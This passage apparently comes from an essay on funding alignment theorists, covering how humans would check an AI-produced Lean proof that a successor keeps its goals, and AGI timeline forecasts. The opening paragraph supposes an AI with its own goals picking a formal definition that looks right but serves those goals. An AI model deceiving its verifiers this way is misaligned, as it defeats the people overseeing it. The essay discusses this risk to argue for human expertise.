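Suppose an AI system produces a Lean proof that its successor will keep its goals. A checker can confirm the proof in hours, but a person has to read the formal definition of "keep its goals" and see whether it leaves out something dangerous. Someone who has spent years trying such definitions and watching them fail is more likely to notice. If the system has goals of its own, it might choose a definition that looks right but suits those goals. The 3-SAT result was a mild version of this problem, because the question was exact and nobody suspected the model of trying to deceive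 them, but OpenAI still turned to people who had thought about the question for decades.

On this view, a funder should pay theorists now for expertise it may need later. A three-month fellowship would not give anyone that expertise, and a theorist who left the field after being refused funding would take it with them. The funder would probably need only a few such theorists, though they should not all share the same assumptions.

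Kidd's critic in that discussion warned that the plan to leave alignment to a moderately capable AI system fails if AI then improves very suddenly, because there would be no time to use the system's work. Kidd was not sure what research would help in that case. He thought proofs of alignment that hold the first time might be vital, or that perhaps researchers should just do the same work faster.

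### How much time is left?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who runs Iliad, thinks there may be almost no time left. He called it plausible, but did not predict, that continued racing would bring superintelligence by Christmas 2026. He also thought it plausible that a strong form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was imminent or already under way. He acknowledged that his date was much earlier than that of any existing forecast, including *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people had considered absurdly fast.

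The median answer in MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers implied a slower timeline, with AGI in about 2032. The researchers answered three years before AI solved the problems described here, so some of them may now expect AGI sooner.

A project that began in January 2027 and took as long as logical induction would finish in spring 2030, which is in time under the slower forecast but more than three years late under the faster one. If AI cut the same project to four months, it would finish in May 2027, which is still too late if Gietelink Oldenziel's date is right. MIRI's leaders used similar reasoning when they gave up on the agent foundations team, although they had longer timelines in mind.

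Whom to fund also depends on the forecast. If only months remain, money for training is mostly wasted, because newcomers would barely have started their research, and it would make more sense to pay people like Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who can start immediately. If AGI arrives in 2032, someone who enters the field in 2027 could have almost five years to become expert enough to tell whether an AI system has proved the right theorem.
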